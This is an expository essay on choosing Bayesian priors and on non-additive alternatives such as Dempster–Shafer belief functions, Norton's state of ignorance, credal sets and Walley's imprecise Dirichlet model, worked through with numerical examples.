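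Under this prior, the log-odds at age 50 has a standard deviation of 25 × √(1 + 50²), or about 1,250. It has only a 0.3% probability of falling between −4.6 and 4.6, the range that corresponds to chances of heart disease between 1% and 99%. In about half the simulated populations, nearly every 50-year-old has heart disease, and in the other half almost none do.

A more moderate prior gives the log-odds at age 50 a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, which centres the chance on 12%, with a 95% range from 2% to 49%. It gives the change in log-odds per decade a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the odds probably rise with age but might not.

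| Event | Wide prior | Moderate prior |
|---|---|---|
| The chance at age 50 is below 1% or above 99% | 99.7% | 0.5% |
| Of 100 people aged 50, all or none have the disease | 99.7% | 1% |
| The chance rises with age | 50% | 84% |

The moderate prior can still fail at other ages. At age 20, it gives a 73% probability that more than one person in a hundred has heart disease. That hardly matters in a study of people aged 40 to 70, but for a study of students we would have to revise the prior, and perhaps also the assumption that log-odds change steadily with age.

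Seaman and colleagues recommended choosing priors for the chances of disease at ages 40 and 60, which are easier to think about, and deriving the prior for the coefficients from them. But they gave both chances uniform priors. If the two chances are also independent, the prior makes the disease as likely to become rarer with age as more common. Kamary and Robert thought this inconsistent with what everyone expects.

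Simulation can also show that a prior no longer fits after the model changes. Bürkner and Vehtari (2025), in *Prior specification for regression models*, analyse the reaction times of 18 people deprived of sleep. Their prior for the average time, centred on 250 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 100, works well. They then deliberately reuse it in a model of the *logarithm* of the time, where 250 corresponds to about 10¹⁰⁸ milliseconds. The simulated data are absurd, so they replace the prior with one centred on 5, which corresponds to about 150 milliseconds.

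Stating the prior as imaginary observations also makes coefficients easier to understand, as *Synthetic Priors* (2026) proposes for logistic regression and related models. *Progression to the mean* (2026) describes a simple version. For a yes-or-no predictor such as smoking, we add one imaginary person with the disease and one without, who inform only the coefficient for smoking. This prior gives a 95% probability that smoking multiplies the odds of disease by a factor between 1/39 and 39. Giving each imaginary person a weight of 2.5 narrows the range to between 1/7.1 and 7.1.

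The version with a weight of 1 has the same shape as a uniform prior on a coin's chance of heads, converted to log-odds. People offered that prior as an expression of ignorance about the coin, but here it is a claim about the effect of smoking that a doctor can assess.

### Comparing the answers

Suppose we examine 20 people aged 50 and find no heart disease, or examine 100 and find 12 cases. The table gives the probability that the next person of that age has the disease, under four priors:

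| Prior at age 50 | No cases in 20 | 12 cases in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds with mean −2, standard deviation 1 | 5.4% | 12% |
| Log-odds with mean −2, standard deviation 2 | 2.7% | 12% |
| Uniform on the chance | 4.5% | 13% |
| Log-odds with mean 0, standard deviation 1,250 | 0.003% | 12% |

Even the worst prior does not distort the estimate when there are 12 cases. When there are none, the first three priors give estimates that differ by a factor of two, and a report should include that range. It should leave out the last prior, which implies that the next person's risk is about 1 in 31,000 after we have examined only 20 people.

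If a decision depends on whether the risk is above 4%, this comparison doesn't settle it. But it shows that the decision rests on opinions about heart disease, which a specialist might improve, or that we need to examine more people.

### Many parameters and convenient shapes

In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, Berger (2004) gives an example of the difficulty Bernardo saw in large models. A study of vehicle fuel economy had about 3,000 parameters, and for some of them there were effectively no data, so the team had to elicit priors from engineers. The engineers knew statistics but still needed extensive training. At first their priors were far too narrow, and those from different experts almost never overlapped. There was no time to elicit priors for the other parameters, and the great majority got formal priors.

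As with the hundred means, priors that look sensible one at a time can be extreme in combination. Suppose a logistic regression has 100 predictors, each coded as −1 or 1, and each coefficient has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log-odds is the sum of 100 such terms, so its standard deviation is 10. The combined prior is therefore as extreme as the earlier vague prior on a single coefficient, with about 65% of its probability on chances below 1% or above 99%. Gelman and colleagues insist on examining the joint behaviour of a prior for this reason. Simulating complete data sets automatically includes this joint behaviour, but reveals its effects only on the quantities that someone checks.

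An expert can usually supply only a few features of a prior, such as its centre and a plausible range, and the analyst fills in the rest with a convenient curve. In the sleep study, the choice of curve made a large difference. The question was by how many milliseconds reaction time increases with each day of sleep loss:

| Prior for the daily increase | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 20 | 11.3 | 7.7 to 15.0 |
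| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 2.3 | 0.4 to 4.1 |
| Student-t, scale 1 | 8.1 | 2.9 to 12.5 |

The last two priors look similar when plotted. But the Student-t prior has fatter tails, so it gives more probability to values far from zero, and the data can move the estimate much further. Very few experts could say which tail matches their beliefs.

Berger concluded that subjective analysis is coherent only as an ideal. If we ask an expert for a range of parameter values on one day and for predictions of data on another, we will almost certainly construct two different priors from the same knowledge. He did not consider vague proper priors a safe alternative. When an improper prior leads to an improper posterior, replacing it with a very wide proper prior often gives an answer that depends on exactly how wide that prior is, as happened with climate sensitivity.

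### Who chooses the range of priors?

Reporting several priors is less convincing if the analyst chose them to agree, so some analysts set a selection criterion in advance. *STAMP* (2026), a study of where basketball players shoot from, simulated 800 data sets under each candidate prior and compared them with benchmarks from league data. Seven candidates passed, and all seven went into the sensitivity analysis. This is better than choosing by eye, but someone still had to pick the candidates, the benchmarks and the pass mark. If the benchmarks come from the same data as the final analysis, those data are also used twice.

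Software can generate the alternatives instead. *bayprior* (2026) describes the package priorsense, which uses *power-scaling*. This raises the prior density to a power slightly above or below 1 and measures how far the posterior moves. But a normal prior raised to a power is still normal, so this would not have uncovered the effect of the tails in the sleep study. Any method explores only some of the ways in which a prior could be different. (One could also update a whole set of priors at once, though someone has to choose the set.)

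Users of formal rules answer that a fixed rule leaves less room for choosing a result. Berger used the name "pseudo-Bayes" for adjusting a prior until the answer looks nice. He accepted that such methods can work well but said they need outside validation. A formal rule can be validated once and then used many times. Berger gave a psychiatrist a simple recipe, based on Jeffreys priors, for finding the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease. In simulations with samples of 20, its 95% intervals missed the true value between 4.7% and 5.6% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

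There are many formal rules for choosing a prior, so the analyst must still choose among them. Berger replied that when people compare how the candidates perform, one prior, usually a reference prior, tends to be clearly best. Kamary and Robert add that the rules often give similar results. They used the lengths of 200 Swiss banknotes to predict which were counterfeit. Under normal priors with standard deviations of 10, 25, 100 and 900, the estimated coefficient for length was −0.02, −0.09, −0.64 and −1.11, respectively. A flat prior, the Jeffreys prior and the prior from a third standard rule all gave about −1.10.

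In this example the formal rules clearly did better than the arbitrary normal priors. The intercept, α, is the log-odds for a note of zero length, and its estimate from the data is near 233. A prior standard deviation of 25 makes that value almost impossible, although it is far too wide for the coefficient of length. An analyst who measured length from the average note, instead of from zero, would have avoided the problem without a formal rule.

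Agreement among the rules is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kass and Wasserman warn that two default priors may give the same answer more because the priors are similar than because the data are strong. In the example of the daughters of beautiful parents, uniform priors on the difference in chances and on the difference in log-odds agree, and both are badly wrong. Kass and Wasserman say the only completely reliable way to find out how much an informative prior would change the answer is to use one.

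## Giving up additivity: belief functions and Norton's state of ignorance

Someone who knows too little about Sirius to state an informative prior can't give every uncertain proposition about it the same probability, because probabilities have to add up. Two theories therefore drop additivity. Glenn Shafer's belief functions, which build on work by the statistician Arthur Dempster, let evidence support a group of hypotheses without supporting any particular one of them. Norton's theory also drops the assumption that a degree of belief is a number.

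### Mass, belief and plausibility

A person who uses a belief function has one unit of *mass* to distribute. Mass can go to a set of hypotheses and stay there, without being divided among the members. Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, gives the standard definitions for any proposition A:

- The *belief* in A, Bel(A), is the total mass on sets whose members all make A true.
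- The *plausibility* of A, Pl(A), is the total mass on sets with at least one member that makes A true.

The plausibility of A is therefore 1 minus the belief in the negation of A. If all the mass is on single hypotheses, belief and plausibility are equal, and the belief function is an ordinary probability distribution.

Someone with no evidence about Sirius puts all the mass on the whole list of hypotheses, which gives the *vacuous* belief function. "Life" and every other uncertain proposition then have belief 0 and plausibility 1, whether the list has two hypotheses or three.

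The same idea works for an unknown number. Denœux asks how a probability distribution could represent evidence that a quantity lies between two limits, and nothing more. A belief function does this by assigning all its mass to the interval as a whole. For the glass of wine and water, "no more water than wine" has belief 0 and plausibility 1 whichever of the two ratios we use.

Now suppose we receive a report of life around Sirius that has a 0.6 probability of being reliable. If it is reliable, there is life, so we put a mass of 0.6 on "life". We learn nothing from it if it is unreliable, so we leave the remaining 0.4 on the whole list.

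| Proposition | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 0.6 | 1 |
| No life | 0 | 0.4 |
| Planets | 0.6 | 1 |
| No planets | 0 | 0.4 |

The first two rows are the same on both lists, and dividing "no life" into ninety-nine hypotheses wouldn't change them. The last two rows can only be stated on the longer list, where life requires a planet. A prior could not reproduce this table, because it would have to give "no life" a probability of 0.4, although nobody has reported any evidence against life.

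The figure of 0.6 comes from experience with similar sources. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer imagines that Betty tells him a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like Betty have been reliable 90% of the time, so he believes her to degree 0.9, even though none of the earlier witnesses mentioned a tree. The frequency describes the witnesses, so he doesn't need to know how often trees fall on cars.

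### Dempster's rule

To combine two independent pieces of evidence, we use *Dempster's rule*:

1. Multiply each mass from the first belief function by each mass from the second.
2. Give each product to the set of hypotheses that the two original sets have in common.
3. Discard any product whose sets have nothing in common, and divide the others by their total.

Suppose a second report, with a probability of 0.5 of being reliable, says that Sirius has no life.

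| | Second report reliable (0.5) | Second report unreliable (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First report reliable (0.6) | Contradiction: 0.30 | Life: 0.30 |
| First report unreliable (0.4) | No life: 0.20 | Whole list: 0.20 |

The reports can't both be reliable, so we discard 0.30 and divide the rest by 0.70. This leaves a belief of 0.43 in life and 0.29 in no life, with the other 0.29 on the whole list. If the second report had agreed with the first and been equally reliable, the belief in life would have been 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. These figures do not depend on which list we use.

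Combining evidence with the vacuous belief function leaves the evidence unchanged, so a person who starts in ignorance ends up with exactly what the evidence supports. If the evidence is combined with a uniform prior instead, the result again depends on which list of possibilities is used. The first report alone raises the probability of life from 1/2 to 5/7 on the list of two, and from 1/3 to 5/9 on the list of three.

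### Turning beliefs into bets

A belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 don't determine how much someone should pay for a promise of £1 if there is life. Philippe Smets separated believing from betting in his version of the theory, the *transferable belief model*. In this model, people reason with belief functions, and when they have to act, they turn the belief function into a probability distribution by dividing each mass equally among the members of its set. Smets called the results *pignistic* probabilities, from the Latin for a wager.

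| List | Betting probability of life, no evidence | After the report of life |
|---|---|---|
| Two hypotheses | 1/2 | 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.80 |
| Three hypotheses | 1/3 | 0.6 + 0.4/3 = 0.73 |
| Life and 99 ways of being lifeless | 1/100 | 0.6 + 0.4/100 = 0.604 |

The telescope buyer, whose threshold is 3/4, would again pay on the first list and refuse on the second. *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (2012) calls it ironic that equal division is the principle of insufficient reason, since people had adopted belief functions mainly to avoid that principle.

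Equal division does much less harm here than in a prior, though, because it applies only to the mass that the evidence leaves uncommitted. A longer list therefore cannot lower the betting probability of life below 0.6. Combining a uniform prior on the hundred hypotheses with the same report would have given life a probability of about 0.025.

In *Decision under Uncertainty* (2013), Smets calls the rule the "generalized insufficient reason principle" and sets out to justify what others had proposed only intuitively. He also considers why we should use belief functions if we will bet with probabilities in the end. One reason is that belief functions and betting probabilities respond differently to evidence. Suppose that, after the report of life, a survey finds planets around Sirius. If we update the belief function first, the uncommitted 0.4 now covers only "life" and "planets but no life",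 and the betting probability of life is 0.80. If we start from the betting probabilities on the list of three and condition on planets, we get 0.85. Smets's model requires us to update the belief function first.

This can lose the person money. Before the survey, their betting probabilities make it fair to pay 85p for a promise of £1 if there is life, with a refund if there are no planets. If the survey finds planets, they will sell the same promise for 80p. They lose 5p if there are planets and break even if there are none.

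According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), Smets dealt with the dependence on the list by assuming that people choose a "betting frame" before they decide. For a bet on life alone, the frame might be the list of two. But choosing the list to suit the decision still exposes people to the guaranteed loss we saw earlier with uniform priors. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) acknowledges that the choice of betting frame matters. When all we know about an unknown chance is a range of possible values, the paper's preferred frame gives the same betting probabilities as a uniform prior over those values. For the coin, that brings back the question of why the prior should be uniform over the chance of heads and not over its square.

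Wilson (1993), in *Decision-making with belief functions and pignistic probabilities*, proposed considering every refinement of the list. Splitting "no life" ever more finely lowers the betting probability of life towards its belief, and splitting "life" raises it towards its plausibility. After the report, the betting probability therefore ranges from 0.6 to 1. This range no longer depends on anyone's list, but it includes the telescope buyer's threshold of 3/4, so it doesn't settle the decision.

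Shafer would not regard that as a failure. He saw no reason why a person must name a single price at which they would both buy and sell a promise. Someone could pay up to 60p for the promise about Sirius and refuse to sell it for less than £1, or decline to gamble. That answer works for a bet, which people can refuse, but the astronomer has to choose between buying the telescope and going without it.

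Another rule rescales the plausibilities of the single hypotheses so that they sum to 1. It has the advantage that combining evidence before or after the conversion gives the same answer. But *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* finds no argument for basing decisions on it. The rule also gives life probabilities of 5/7 and 5/9 after the report, the same values as starting from uniform priors.

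### Does the evidence prove it, or make it probable?

Bayesians can explain a probability as a betting rate, and Shafer reported in an early defence of the theory that critics often asked what a degree of belief means if it isn't one. Smets (2000) lists several incompatible answers, including lower bounds on an unknown probability, and blames much of the confusion in the literature on calling them all "Dempster–Shafer theory".

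Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, interpreted the belief in A as the probability that the evidence *proves* A. He doubted that this is what people usually want to know. When a circuit fails, an engineer wants the probability that a component is faulty, not the probability that the evidence proves it faulty. Shafer replied that the probability of a fault sometimes doesn't exist, because nobody has the frequencies or other evidence needed to construct it.

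Shafer's standard illustration is a message in a code that the sender chose at random. We know the probability of each code, but not what the sender was likely to say. Laskey (2013) tests this in *Belief in Belief Functions* with two stories in which a spy tries to discover whether an enemy will attack at dawn and sends the word BANANA.

| | First code (probability 1/3) | Second code (probability 2/3) |
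|---|---|---|
| First story | BANANA means "I could not find out" | BANANA means "no attack" |
| Second story | BANANA means either "no attack" or "I could not find out" | BANANA means "no attack" |

The belief in "no attack" is 2/3 in both stories, because only the second code lets us conclude this. A Bayesian treats the stories differently. If the spy learned that there would be no attack, she would send BANANA with probability 2/3 in the first story and with certainty in the second. If she learned nothing, she would send it with probability 1/3 in either. Whatever the prior on what she found, the message therefore multiplies the odds that she learned "no attack", rather than nothing, by two in the first story and by three in the second.

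Laskey also points out that the first story's belief function matches a Bayesian analysis in which "no attack" and "I could not find out" are equally probable beforehand. A critic could say that the uniform prior has only moved from the hypotheses to the messages. Shafer's supporters deny this, because they assign no probability to the messages. Shafer's own version of the example assumes that each code gives the received word a single meaning, which is not true in Laskey's second story.

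Even so, the objection is good. The second story contains extra information that favours "no attack" whatever we think of spies, and the belief function leaves it out. We can reasonably refuse to invent a prior, but that shouldn't require us to ignore a comparison on which nearly all priors agree.

Pearl found a related problem with rules such as "hepatitis leads to this complication". Many computer systems of the time gave each rule a mass and combined the rules with Dempster's rule. Suppose the complication follows hepatitis with strength 0.9 and cirrhosis with strength 0.7, and a patient certainly has one of the two. Our belief in the complication should be at least 0.7, but it comes out as 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, because the argument needs both rules to hold. If we divided hepatitis into four types, each with strength 0.9, the belief would fall to 0.46. Encoding rules this way therefore makes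 belief depend on how finely we divide the alternatives, a dependence that the belief function for life around Sirius had avoided.

### Prisoners and sandwiches

Art, Bob and Carl are in prison. One of them will be executed, and Art gives each a probability of 1/3. The guard may not tell Art whether he will be executed, but agrees to name another prisoner who will be released. He names Carl. If Art applies Dempster's rule to "Carl will be released", his belief that he will be executed rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The same would have happened if the guard had named Bob, so asking the guard apparently doubles the odds of Art's execution whichever name he hears.

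The correct probability depends on how the guard chooses a name when Art is the one who will die. If the guard names Carl with probability q in that case, Art's probability of execution after hearing Carl's name is q/(1 + q), which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Pearl objected that Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 for both belief and plausibility, as if Art knew how the guard chooses.

Shafer answered that a Bayesian who conditions on "Carl will be released" makes the same mistake. The guard always names someone other than Art, which biases the information, and Dempster's rule requires evidence without such bias. This is a fair defence of the rule, but it makes the rule harder to use. Shafer admitted that he could not state the requirement precisely without specifying how the information is chosen, which takes the kind of probability model that Art lacks.

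Pearl's other example does not involve a misleading guard. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter tosses a fair coin and guesses ham if it lands heads and turkey if it lands tails. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter guesses correctly. Paul's belief that he will win is 0, because neither side of the coin guarantees a win. If he learned which sandwich Mary had made, his belief would rise to 1/2 in either case, because one side of the coin would then guarantee a win.

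Pearl thought this violated a basic principle of reasoning. If a belief would be at least 1/2 whichever of two things we learned, it should be at least 1/2 already. Someone who acted on these beliefs might pay to find out what was in the sandwich, though the answer could not affect Paul's chance of winning.

Shafer did not accept the principle in general. It relies on conditioning, which he thought has a clear meaning only when a probability model specifies what we may learn. He also noted that sets of priors can violate it. But he conceded that the violation seems odd when we know in advance, as Paul does, that we will learn one of exactly two things. Smets's equal division gives Paul a betting probability of 1/2 from the start, and would even if Paul distinguished five kinds of ham. The choice of list does not affect this bet, because the coin is fair whatever Mary put in the sandwich.

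### The same tosses, two answers

Shafer compared his theory with the Bayesian one in *Two Theories of Probability*. Seidenfeld replied in *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions* (1978). He welcomed the break with additivity and thought an interval from 0 to 1 properly expressed ignorance about a bent coin, but he rejected Dempster's rule as a replacement for conditioning.

In an example that he took from Shafer's book, a coin has a chance of heads of either 0.9 or 0.3. It lands heads, then tails. Shafer's method for statistical evidence gives a hypothesis, or a group of them, a belief of

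1 − (highest likelihood outside the group) / (highest likelihood overall)

We can apply this to both tosses together, for which the likelihoods are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Or we can apply it to each toss separately and combine the results with Dempster's rule:

| Method | Belief in 0.9 | Belief in 0.3 | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tosses together | 0 | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| One toss at a time | 2/9 | 6/9 | 1/9 |

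A Bayesian gets the same posterior with either method. Shafer saw an advantage in the second method, because it reflects the conflict between a toss that favours 0.9 and one that favours 0.3. He also pointed out that the plausibilities of the two hypotheses are in the ratio 3 to 7 under both methods.

Seidenfeld replied that if exposing conflict is a virtue, we could expose more by summarising the same tosses in many ways, such as the share of heads in every second or third toss, and combining the summaries. But once we know the total number of heads and tails, these summaries add no information about the coin's bias.

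Dempster's rule can also lose information. Suppose that two instruments take readings together, and we know how each instrument's errors are distributed but want to learn the correlation between them. Either instrument's errors alone give no information about the correlation, so each set gives a vacuous belief function. Combining the two by Dempster's rule gives another vacuous belief function, although comparing the errors pair by pair could reveal the correlation very accurately.

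Shafer restricted the rule to physically independent observations and "distinct" bodies of evidence, which excludes these cases. Seidenfeld objected that the theory gives no way to tell when evidence is distinct, whereas a Bayesian can check independence with the probability model. In one of Shafer's examples, the evidence about a house's history included stubs in the attic and a neighbour's memories, and Seidenfeld asked how we are supposed to know that these are independent. Walley (1987), in *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence*, later worked out which representations of evidence let us combine independent observations correctly, and which agree with Bayes' rule.

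### Estimating a chance without a prior

Cuzzolin's survey groups the current methods of statistical inference with belief functions into four families, which extend likelihood, Bayesian, fiducial and frequentist methods. (*Fiducial* inference is the statistician Ronald Fisher's attempt to derive a distribution for the unknown without a prior.) The engineer who has seen ten pump trials without a failure can try two of them.

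The likelihood method sets the plausibility of each value of θ, the chance of failure, to its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood. A set of values gets the plausibility of its most plausible member. After ten trials without a failure, "θ is at least 0.1" has a plausibility of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so "θ is below 0.1" has a belief of 0.65. Describing the pump by θ² or by its log-odds would not change these figures, because they depend only on likelihoods and not on the width of a range. If the engineer later obtains a prior, combining it with this belief function by Dempster's rule gives the ordinary posterior.

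However, the difficulty Seidenfeld described remains. Cuzzolin reports, as a major objection to the likelihood method, that calculating beliefs and then combining them gives a different result from combining the data first. The method also produces only belief functions whose sets are nested, which are a small part of what the theory can express.

Dempster's own approach belongs to the fiducial family. It assumes that each trial has a hidden number, uniform between 0 and 1, and that the pump fails if this number is no greater than θ. The pump did not fail in any of the ten trials, so θ must be below all ten hidden numbers. The pump can fail in the next trial only if that trial's hidden number is smaller than the other ten, which has a probability of 1/11. Nothing guarantees a failure, because θ could be zero. So a failure in the next trial has belief 0 and plausibility 1/11, or 9.1%.

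The engineer's limit is 10%, so this range gives her a clear answer without a prior. But the answer isn't neutral. The person who put a uniform prior on the chance of two failures in a row gets a probability of 15.4%, well outside the range. Cuzzolin objects that nobody can observe the hidden numbers, and that other hidden mechanisms could explain the same data. Choosing a mechanism is therefore also an assumption, and it may be harder to judge than a prior.

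### One degree of belief for every uncertain proposition

Norton blames the paradoxes on the requirement that beliefs be probabilities, not on indifference or invariance. He regards those two principles as close to platitudes, because both amount to the rule that beliefs shouldn't differ unless the reasons for them do. He represents complete ignorance by assigning every uncertain proposition the same degree of belief, I, which lies between certainty and complete disbelief. Degrees in his theory can be greater or smaller than one another but need not be numbers.

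Norton reaches this result a second way, by exchanging propositions with their negations instead of merging the hypotheses on a list. Suppose a coded message is about to arrive, and the number 6 means "sea" in one code book and "not sea" in another. If we know nothing about the matter, switching books should not change how strongly we believe the content of message 6, so we must believe "sea" and "not sea" to the same degree.

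Norton also assumes that a proposition can't have a higher degree than something it implies. For Sirius, this is enough to make "life" and "planets" equal:

1. Life implies planets, so the degree of "life" is at most that of "planets".
2. "No planets" implies "no life", so the degree of "no planets" is at most that of "no life".
3. Each proposition has the same degree as its negation. Step 2 therefore means that the degree of "planets" is at most that of "life".
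4. By steps 1 and 3, the two degrees are equal.

A similar argument applies to every other uncertain proposition. The length of the list doesn't matter, because each hypothesis and every uncertain combination of hypotheses has the same degree, I.

Norton objects to Shafer's vacuous belief function because a belief of 0 is ambiguous. A belief of 0 in "life" means ignorance if the belief in "no life" is also 0, and disbelief if the belief in "no life" is 1. This problem seems minor, because also stating the plausibility of "life", which is 1 for ignorance and 0 for disbelief, removes the ambiguity.

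A more serious problem is that Norton's theory and the vacuous belief function both leave out a difference that matters for decisions. Suppose you can have either £1 if there is life around Sirius or £1 if there are planets. The second offer pays whenever the first does, and it might also pay when the first doesn't, so you should take it even if you know nothing about the star. But "life" and "planets" have the same degree of belief in both accounts, so the choice can't be based on that degree.

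### Can the state of ignorance learn?

Norton's state can accommodate a survey that finds planets around Sirius. "No planets" becomes false, while "life" and "planets but no life" both keep the degree I. But suppose we instead receive the earlier signal, which is four times as probable if there is life. This should make us more confident of life without making us certain. Bayes' rule would multiply the prior odds by four, but I does not provide any odds to multiply. Norton accepts that I can be neither added like a probability nor updated by Bayes' rule. He argues that the state is still useful because it is the starting point of an inductive logic suited to certain indeterministic physical systems.

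Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, agrees with Norton about the problem. Someone with a uniform prior over 20,000 possible lengths for *The Tempest* gives a probability of 1/20,000 to the claim that it has exactly 16,633 words. They might give a similar probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of a 1956 film based on the play. Only the second claim would be astonishing if true. A single prior gives both a low probability, although we have evidence against only the second.

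In reply, he proposes representing ignorance instead with a set of ordinary priors, each of which can learn by Bayes' rule. He finds it unclear how Norton's I could ever change. One of his examples uses three priors, each giving 0.9 to a different one of three hypotheses and 0.05 to each of the other two. Applied to Sirius, these priors put the probability of life between 0.05 and 0.9 before the signal and between 0.17 and 0.97 after it.

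Norton had already objected that a set of priors does not stay the same when propositions are exchanged with their negations. Applied to a uniform prior on the list of three, the exchange gives each hypothesis the 2/3 that belonged to its negation. The three values then add up to 2, so the result isn't a probability distribution. Benétreau-Dupin answers that Norton gives no compelling reason to demand this much. He asks only that, for each prior in the set and each uncertain proposition, some prior in the set give the proposition the same probability that the first gives its negation.

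The weaker demand seems to capture what was persuasive about the code books. Someone ignorant about the sea should not lean towards "sea" or "not sea", but that doesn't require every uncertain proposition to have the same degree. Benétreau-Dupin concedes that his three priors don't fully meet even the weaker condition. The set of all possible priors does, and by his account it also satisfies Norton's criteria for ignorance, but someone who starts with that set can't learn from the signal either.

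## Using a set of priors

Both of Benétreau-Dupin's proposals, the three priors and the set of all priors, are *credal sets*, which are sets of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. Each prior in the set is additive, but a person who holds the set doesn't choose among them. The *lower probability* of a proposition is the lowest value that any prior in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the highest. When data arrive, the person updates each prior separately by Bayes' rule and finds the new lowest and highest values.

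For example, we could combine the three coherent priors for Sirius that we compared earlier. One was uniform on the three hypotheses, one gave life a probability of 1/2, and one gave planets a probability of 1/2.

| Proposition | Before any data | After the signal | After finding planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 1/4 to 1/2 | 4/7 to 4/5 | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| Planets | 1/2 to 3/4 | 5/7 to 9/10 | 1 |

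These numbers can be read as prices. Before seeing any data, this person would pay up to 25p for a promise of £1 if there is life, and would sell the promise for 50p or more. *Respecting evidence* (Smith 2022) quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who defends such ranges by arguing that a precise probability commits us to very definite beliefs even when the evidence comes nowhere near supporting them.

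A credal set also contains information that the ranges leave out. Since life needs a planet, every prior gives "planets" at least as high a probability as "life". So even the set of all priors, unlike Norton's state of ignorance and the vacuous belief function, explains why £1 if there are planets is a better offer than £1 if there is life.

### The set of all priors

The set of all priors gives every uncertain proposition a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (Giang 2012) shows that merging hypotheses turns the set of all priors on a long list into the set of all priors on the shorter one, so the set passes the regrouping check. It also passes the re-expression check, because the change-of-variable rule turns every prior for a coin's chance of heads into a prior for the square of that chance, and back again.

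Evidence usually fails to narrow the range of probabilities this set gives. The signal that is four times as probable if there is life turns a prior of p into a posterior of 4p/(1 + 3p), so a prior of 0.25% becomes about 1% and a prior of 96% becomes about 99%. But every posterior between 0 and 1 comes from some prior in the set, so the range for life is still 0 to 1. After ten independent signals of this kind, a prior of one in a hundred million rises only to about 1%, and the set contains far lower priors. The range stays the same unless the evidence rules out a hypothesis completely. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

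We could leave out the extreme priors, as Benétreau-Dupin did with his set of three, which does learn from the signal. But our ignorance of Sirius gives us no reason to set the lowest probability at 0.05 rather than 0.01. According to Smith, Joyce himself outlined such a restriction but did not endorse it, because any such limit amounts to acting on evidence we don't have. The limit also makes the priors depend again on how we list the hypotheses. A minimum of 0.1 for each hypothesis is impossible with a list of eleven, because the probabilities would add up to at least 1.1.

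### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

For repeated observations, Walley (1996) found a smaller set of priors whose range of probabilities starts at 0 to 1 and narrows as observations accumulate. His standard example is drawing marbles from a closed bag when we don't know what colours it contains. We can't write down a definitive list of colours, so he required that the conclusions not depend on the list.

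His *imprecise Dirichlet model* uses Dirichlet distributions, which extend the Beta family to more than two categories. Like a Beta prior, a Dirichlet prior acts as if the person had already seen some imaginary observations in each category. The model fixes the total number of imaginary observations, s, and includes every way of dividing them among the categories. If n of N real observations fall in a category, the probability that the next one does lies between

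n / (N + s) and (n + s) / (N + s)

The lower value assumes that all the imaginary observations fell in other categories, and the upper value that they all fell in this one.

| Data | Range with s = 1 | Range with s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 heads in 3 tosses | 0.75 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| 0 heads in 10 tosses | 0 to 0.091 | 0 to 0.167 |
| 1 red marble in 6 | 0.143 to 0.286 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
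| 300 heads in 1,000 tosses | 0.2997 to 0.3007 | 0.2994 to 0.3014 |

The number of categories does not appear in the formula. If we split "not red" into "blue" and "green", their imaginary observations can still add up to anything from 0 to s. Reference priors also gave an answer that didn't depend on the number of categories, but they needed a different prior for each category, whereas here we can use one set of priors for every question. Coolen and Augustin's *Learning from multinomial data* offers an alternative that also assumes nothing about the number of categories.

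The model does less well on the second check. Suppose a coin lands heads twice, and we want the probability that the next two tosses are both heads. With s = 2, the lower probability depends slightly on how we describe the tosses: it is 0.30 if we apply the model to single tosses and 0.33 if we apply it to pairs. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, lists as an open question whether invariance under reparametrisation is even meaningful for this model.

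### How large should s be?

The range has width s/(N + s), so s is the number of observations needed to halve the initial width. As s shrinks to zero, the model approaches the Haldane prior, which gives probability 1 to a fourth head after three heads in three tosses. As s grows without limit, the model approaches the set of all priors, and observations no longer narrow the range.

Bernard suggests setting s to 1 or 2. One argument for these values is that the set should include the standard priors for the same problem. For a coin, s = 1 includes the Jeffreys prior and s = 2 includes the uniform prior. With m categories, though, s would have to be at least m to include the uniform prior, and the range would again depend on the list of categories. Bernard excludes the uniform prior, arguing that it gives unreasonable results when there are many categories.

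Another argument comes from significance tests. Suppose a process gives 8 successes and 2 failures, and we test whether its chance of success is at most 1/2. The *p-value* is the probability of results as extreme as these if the chance is exactly 1/2. In Bernard's calculation, it varies from 11/1,024 to 56/1,024, depending on when the experimenter planned to stop and whether we count results exactly as extreme as the observed one. With s = 1, the model's lower and upper probabilities that the chance is at most 1/2 are exactly these two values. Unlike those from Jeffreys's rule, they don't depend on when the experimenter planned to stop.

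These arguments support small values of s, but they don't settle whether it should be 1 or 2. The choice affects the decision of the engineer who has seen ten pump trials without a failure. With s = 1, the probability of a failure next time is at most 9.1%, as with Dempster's method. That is under her 10% limit, so she can install the pump. With s = 2, the probability could be as high as 16.7%, and the model doesn't determine whether she should install it. The choice of s is a judgement about how quickly to learn from pump trials, so it should depend on what she knows about pumps.

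### What near-ignorance assumes

Before any data, the model gives a range of 0 to 1 for the probability that the next observation falls in any given category. This is called *near-ignorance* rather than ignorance because the model is not vacuous about everything. For a coin with s = 2, no prior in the set gives more than a 2% probability to a chance of heads between 0.49 and 0.51, so the model almost rules out an ordinary coin before the first toss.

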